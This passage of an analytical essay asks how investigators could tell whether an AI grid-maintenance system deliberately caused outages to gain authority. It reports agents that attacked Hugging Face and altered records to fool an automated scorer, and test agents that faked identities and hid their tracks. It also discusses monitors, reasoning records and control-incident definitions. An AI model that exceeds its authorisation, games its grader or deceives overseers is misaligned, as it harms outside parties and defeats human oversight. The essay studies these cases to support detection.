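The figure was also wrong. The hospital had searched for suspicious incidents more carefully on her shifts, and had judged incidents suspicious partly because she was present. In *Elementary Statistics on Trial*, Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong used corrected data and allowed for ordinary differences between nurses, which raised the estimated chance of such a coincidence to about 1 in 25. The ward had slightly fewer deaths in her three years there than in the three years before.

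The Royal Statistical Society's 2022 report *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence?* warns investigators that a cluster of deaths can have innocent causes, such as sicker patients or a nurse who works more night shifts. It recommends protecting the people who assess the evidence from information that could bias them. Engineers investigating power grid failures could likewise classify each fault before learning which AI system was in charge.

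The hospitals that employed the nurse Niels Högel did too little about a real pattern of deaths during his shifts. But a maintenance system that is always on duty will be present whether or not it caused the outage, so its presence has a likelihood ratio of 1 and isn't evidence.

### Traders who sold relief from congestion

The California electricity crisis of 2000–01 is a human precedent on a real power grid. Wholesale prices soared, and the state had rolling blackouts. The grid's operator paid companies to relieve congestion, which occurs when people plan to send more power along a line than it can carry. Some traders at Enron, an energy company, had found ways to profit from this. In one scheme, they submitted false estimates of demand so that a line would look congested, then collected payments for correcting the problem. In another, they collected payments for relieving congestion without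 relieving any.

The traders created a problem, hid their part in it and sold the remedy, but they wanted money rather than authority. The false congestion was also closer to an exaggerated threat than to a manufactured crisis, because it appeared in the schedules but not on the power lines.

The best evidence of the traders' intent was their own words. In 2002, federal regulators published memos in which lawyers had described the schemes, and Enron's former head of western power trading pleaded guilty to conspiracy. In a recording from January 2001, an Enron trader asked a power plant's operator to invent a reason to shut down. Prices alone could hardly have revealed any of this, since a real shortage also raises prices.

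Economists still disagreed about how much of the price rise came from manipulation. Borenstein, Bushnell and Wolak (2002), in *Measuring Market Inefficiencies in California's Restructured Wholesale Electricity Market*, estimated what prices would have been if every seller had competed. Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000, and they attributed 59 per cent of the increase to market power, meaning sellers' ability to raise prices above the competitive level, with or without fraud. Harvey and Hogan replied that such models left out limits on how power plants run, so the effects of scarcity could look like manipulation.

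In 2003 the federal regulator's staff found widespread manipulation but still considered supply shortages and a badly designed market the root causes of the crisis. An investigation of the grid system could have a similar result. Investigators might prove from its logs that the system deliberately caused one fault, but still not know how many of the winter's other outages it caused.

### When people suspect an attack

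A very large failure can look deliberate because of its size. On 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost power within seconds. Many people suspected a cyberattack, and a Spanish judge opened an inquiry into possible sabotage the next day. In June the Spanish government reported that it had found no sign of a cyberattack. Voltage had risen too high, and power stations had disconnected to protect themselves, which raised the voltage further. A panel of European grid experts described a similar cascade in October.

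Spain's grid operator and power companies still disagreed about who was to blame after the technical explanation. The operator said that power stations had failed to control the voltage as the rules required, while the companies said that the operator had scheduled too few stations capable of doing so. Each side had an interest in blaming the other. An AI provider would also have an interest in blaming others after an outage, and it might control most of the logs.

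In November 2026, Americans began to suspect that AI was causing outages. A communications failure on 13 November grounded flights across the country for nearly five hours, and banks, Microsoft and United Airlines had serious outages around the same time. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said on Fox News that AI programs that write and correct their own code might be overwhelming older systems. Outlook India's *US Outages 2026* (2026) notes that he was repeating an unnamed expert's theory and offered no technical evidence. He also said he was 98 per cent certain that the outages weren't cyberattacks.

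Investigators of the flight disruption focused on a router that a contractor had installed in Arkansas. According to the transport secretary, the installation caused about 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds and overloaded a government system. Investigators didn't yet know why. *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once* (Walker, 2026) reported that the outages probably weren't connected.

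AI may still have contributed to some of the outages. Tangermann (2026), in *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI*, relays a Washington Sun report that banks and the National Security Agency had told Congress about rushed software updates. AI models were finding so many security flaws that organisations were installing more fixes at once than their systems could handle. The headline overstates this evidence, because in that account people caused the outages while trying to protect themselves from AI. *Wave of global tech outages fuels online cyber-attack conspiracy fears* (2026), a summary of a Guardian report, attributes the outages to coincidental glitches, with old infrastructure and hurried AI-driven updates as background factors.

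"AI caused the outages" could mean that AI-written code was unreliable, that AI found flaws which people fixed too quickly, or that an AI caused the outages on purpose. The reports contain some evidence of hurried fixes, only an unnamed expert's theory about the code, and no evidence of a deliberate plan. If the banks are right, AI contributed to some outages though no AI acted outside its instructions.

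### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, investigators faced most of these questions after a real attack by AI agents. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into part of its systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole intrusion and reached some internal datasets and several credentials that give access to its services.

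Nobody outside the agents' own systems yet knew who was behind the attack on Hugging Face. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Discloses Autonomous AI Agent Attack* reported that the company hadn't determined which model powered the agents, or whether the attackers used a hosted commercial model or an open-weight one. It was natural to assume the attackers were human.

The agents turned out to be OpenAI's. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to the intrusion the next day and told the public on 21 July. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. It called the attack an unintended byproduct of the models' attempts to pass the test.

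In May, an agent in training needed a file it couldn't reach, so it left a note asking for it in a software store that many agents shared. Other agents found the note and added their own, turning the store into a message board. In early July the agents used the store so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some of the weaknesses and resumed testing on 7 July, but the people in charge of its response hadn't grasped how important the message board was. The outage was a small AI-made accident. Agents caused it while acting outside their instructions, but nobody has suggested that they wanted the store to fail, and the outage interrupted their work.

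After testing resumed, agents built a new message board. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used it and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The test required each agent to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden code as proof. The test's designers estimate that the method the instructions required couldn't work on 30 to 40 per cent of the software.

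The agents soon worked out how to produce the codes without breaking in. But they thought an automated scorer would read the records of their work and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI hadn't set up that check, so the agents could have passed just by submitting the codes they already had.

METR used an AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' work. It also found that 66 had a broader interest in gaining access or credentials, as we would expect from instrumental convergence. These agents took access without waiting for anyone to grant it, so their behaviour was closer to direct power-seeking than to a manufactured crisis.

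The investigation shows fairly clearly that AI agents carried out the attack and that many recognised it was outside their task. One reasoned, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." It is less clear whether they foresaw the harm. Some raised ethical concerns, and one avoided restarting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but these concerns rarely stopped an agent from taking part. METR describes no attempt to make people depend on the agents, and the agents never offered Hugging Face any help.

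About 7 per cent of the records METR studied contained false entries that agents had made on purpose. The agents' stated aim was to fool the scorer, and METR found only rare and weak signs that they were trying to avoid human notice. An investigator who couldn't see the agents' reasoning could easily have mistaken the false entries for an attempt to hide the attack from people.

METR's conclusion about motive has limits. The records were so long that investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. METR saw no sign that the model lied but couldn't rule it out. Staff also didn't have time to check the classification of motives in detail, and the investigation didn't cover how training had produced the behaviour.

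### What the agents in a British test understood

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models, found foresight harder to judge. It ran a hacking exercise on a simulated network 122 times, using agents based on seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of those runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in 1 of its 35 runs.

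In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. When someone challenged the agent, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. On 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no resulting harm.

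The false identities are weaker evidence than they seem that the agent knew it was deceiving real people. The agent was taking part in a simulated exercise with real internet access, and AISI can't say when it understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought the people were fictional. An agent that thinks it is deceiving fictional characters may plan every step without foreseeing any real harm.

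It's also debatable how clearly the agents were breaking their instructions. AISI hadn't told them what they couldn't do online, according to Pinsent Masons, a law firm that summarised its technical report. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made the exercise look impossible within its intended limits. But that mistake can't fully explain the behaviour, because agents sometimes did the same when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise as intended.

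These incidents don't resemble a manufactured crisis, because the agents were trying to finish an exercise and offered nobody a remedy. The incidents do show that an AI can carry out a long deception for a goal someone gave it. Deception is therefore weaker evidence of a hidden goal than it might seem.

### Control incidents

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published voluntary guidance on such events: NIST, which sets technical standards; the National Security Agency; and CISA, which helps protect computer networks and infrastructure. The agencies use "SI", short for super intelligence, for highly capable AI. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, an "SI control incident" occurs when one or more AI agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the operator's limits on the task or the measures that ensure human oversight. A near-miss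 is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed the agent to take it. If an agent obeys a command that a hacker hid in a web page, its action counts as instructed under the guidance. The attack on Hugging Face fits the definition of a control incident because no person told the agents to carry it out.

The definition covers cause and instructions but doesn't require foresight or purpose. This is practical because a company can report an incident and stop the agent without first proving intent. But we could learn little from a count of control incidents about how many were deliberate attempts to gain authority. The definition also refers to actions, so it might not clearly cover a maintenance system that deliberately let a transformer fail by doing nothing.

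In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the co-founder of a security company objects that NIST's guidance mainly addresses organisations that train or test AI, while most of the harm falls on others. He also criticises the exclusion of agents that obey a hacker's hidden commands. His company has a commercial interest in a broader definition, but victims do need protection whoever gave the order. The exclusion helps with attribution because it separates hijacked agents from those that departed from their task without outside direction.

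### Intent in law

Courts draw a similar distinction between foresight and purpose. The Model Penal Code, an influential guide to American criminal law from 1962, separates acting purposely from acting knowingly, recklessly or negligently. People act purposely if they want a result, and knowingly if they are practically certain that it will follow. A system that foresaw a blackout but wasn't trying to gain from it would be closer to acting knowingly. English courts sometimes let a jury infer intention from foresight. In a murder trial, jurors may find that a defendant intended a death if it was virtually certain and the defendant knew that.

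Criminal law applies these categories to people and companies, not to AI systems. If the grid system caused a blackout to gain authority and nobody at the company or the developer knew, there might be no person with the intent that a serious crime requires. Prosecutors could still ask whether someone had been reckless in giving the system so much access. *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (Bathaee, 2018) argued that legal tests for intent can fail when nobody can explain why an AI made a decision.

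Lawmakers can partly avoid having to prove intent by making liability depend on something else. The European Union's 2011 rules on energy trading define manipulation partly by whether a trade gives a misleading signal about supply, demand or price. Under a rule like this, a regulator could act against false congestion without proving that an AI intended it. A contract could go further and make the developer pay for every outage, deliberate or not. The developer would still need to know whether a model had planned an outage, because a deliberate one might require retraining the model, while an accident might require only a new switch.

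### Reasoning records

The most direct evidence of a plan is a record of the AI's reasoning at the time. METR used such records to distinguish attempts to fool a scorer from attempts to hide from people. It found that agents altered records of their actions but didn't seem interested in altering their reasoning. This may be because OpenAI tries not to train its models on what they write while reasoning. Penalising suspicious thoughts during training might teach a model to keep them out of the record, and investigators would then lose some of their best evidence.

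Even an honest record may not show what caused an action, since models can write plausible justifications for habits they already have. *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*, an opinion article in Eurasia Review, points out that an AI's later explanation is no substitute for independent logs. It also recommends keeping what investigators observed separate from their guesses about what the agent intended. A record containing the line "an outage would persuade them to drop the approval step" is much stronger evidence if switch data from equipment the AI can't alter shows that the AI caused a fault an hour later.

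### Removing the benefit

Investigators could also test copies of the system in a simulation and vary what it stands to gain. Suppose they run 200 simulated winters in which an outage might lead the managers to hand over control, and another 200 in which the system is told that its authority can't change. The system causes faults in 12 winters of the first group and 2 of the second. If the chance of gaining authority made no difference, the probability that at least 12 of those 14 winters would fall in the first group would be only about 0.6 per cent.

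This would show that the system responds to the prospect of authority, but not that it plans. Training can teach a model to behave differently when it sees certain cues, as with the chatbot that learned to manipulate only susceptible users. Other changes help to separate a plan from a habit or an ordinary equipment failure:

| Change | Plan to gain authority | Habit of causing faults | Equipment failure |
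|---|---|---|---|
| The system learns that its authority can't change | Faults stop | Faults continue | Faults continue |
| The company blocks the usual way of causing faults | The system looks for another way | Faults stop | Faults continue |
| A different system takes over maintenance | Faults stop | Faults stop | Faults continue |

A simulation may not give a clear answer. An AI that planned the crisis might recognise the simulation and behave well throughout, so good behaviour would be weak evidence of innocence. Incidents are also hard to reproduce because AI systems can respond differently to similar situations, according to a NIST workshop summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. Running the simulation many times helps account for random variation, but doesn't help if the simulation leaves out whatever prompted the original behaviour.

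Containing a dangerous model can also make it harder to investigate. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant METR had to rely on records of what the model had done and couldn't question it or test how it would have behaved in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to examine whether agents would have behaved even worse under different conditions, and whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour.

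Comparing earlier and later versions of a model could help show whether training reinforced a behaviour. OpenAI says the research agents trained while the unintended message board was available, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the company traces the behaviour behind the attack to May. If versions from before May rarely looked for other agents in the same test, while later versions did so immediately, training probably reinforced the habit. The agents could still have planned the attack itself, because a habit of looking for messages doesn't explain how they combined new discoveries to get further into Hugging Face's systems.

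### Patterns across incidents

A single outage may have too many possible explanations, but a series of outages can reveal what they have in common, though they may not be independent. In the British tests, some agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left online, so the ten runs with unauthorised actions were not ten independent pieces of evidence about what the models tend to do. Investigators of repeated outages likewise need to check whether an earlier fault or agent led to the later ones.

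Investigators need to decide which pattern would count as evidence before they examine the outages. If a developer monitors 10,000 companies for a pattern that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of appearing at each one by coincidence, it should expect about ten companies to show the pattern by chance. Investigators who notice an unusual pattern afterward should test whether it predicts the next set of outages before they accuse the AI.

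Suppose the electricity company reviews the system's permissions every February, and five of its six serious outages happened in January. If outages were equally likely in every month, the chance of at least five falling in January would be about 1 in 45,000. But if winter weather means half of all outages happen in January anyway, the chance is 11 per cent. The company could test whether the AI is timing outages to precede reviews by choosing future review dates at random and telling the system each date in advance. The weather wouldn't follow those dates, so if outages still clustered before reviews, investigators would have good reason to look more closely at the AI.
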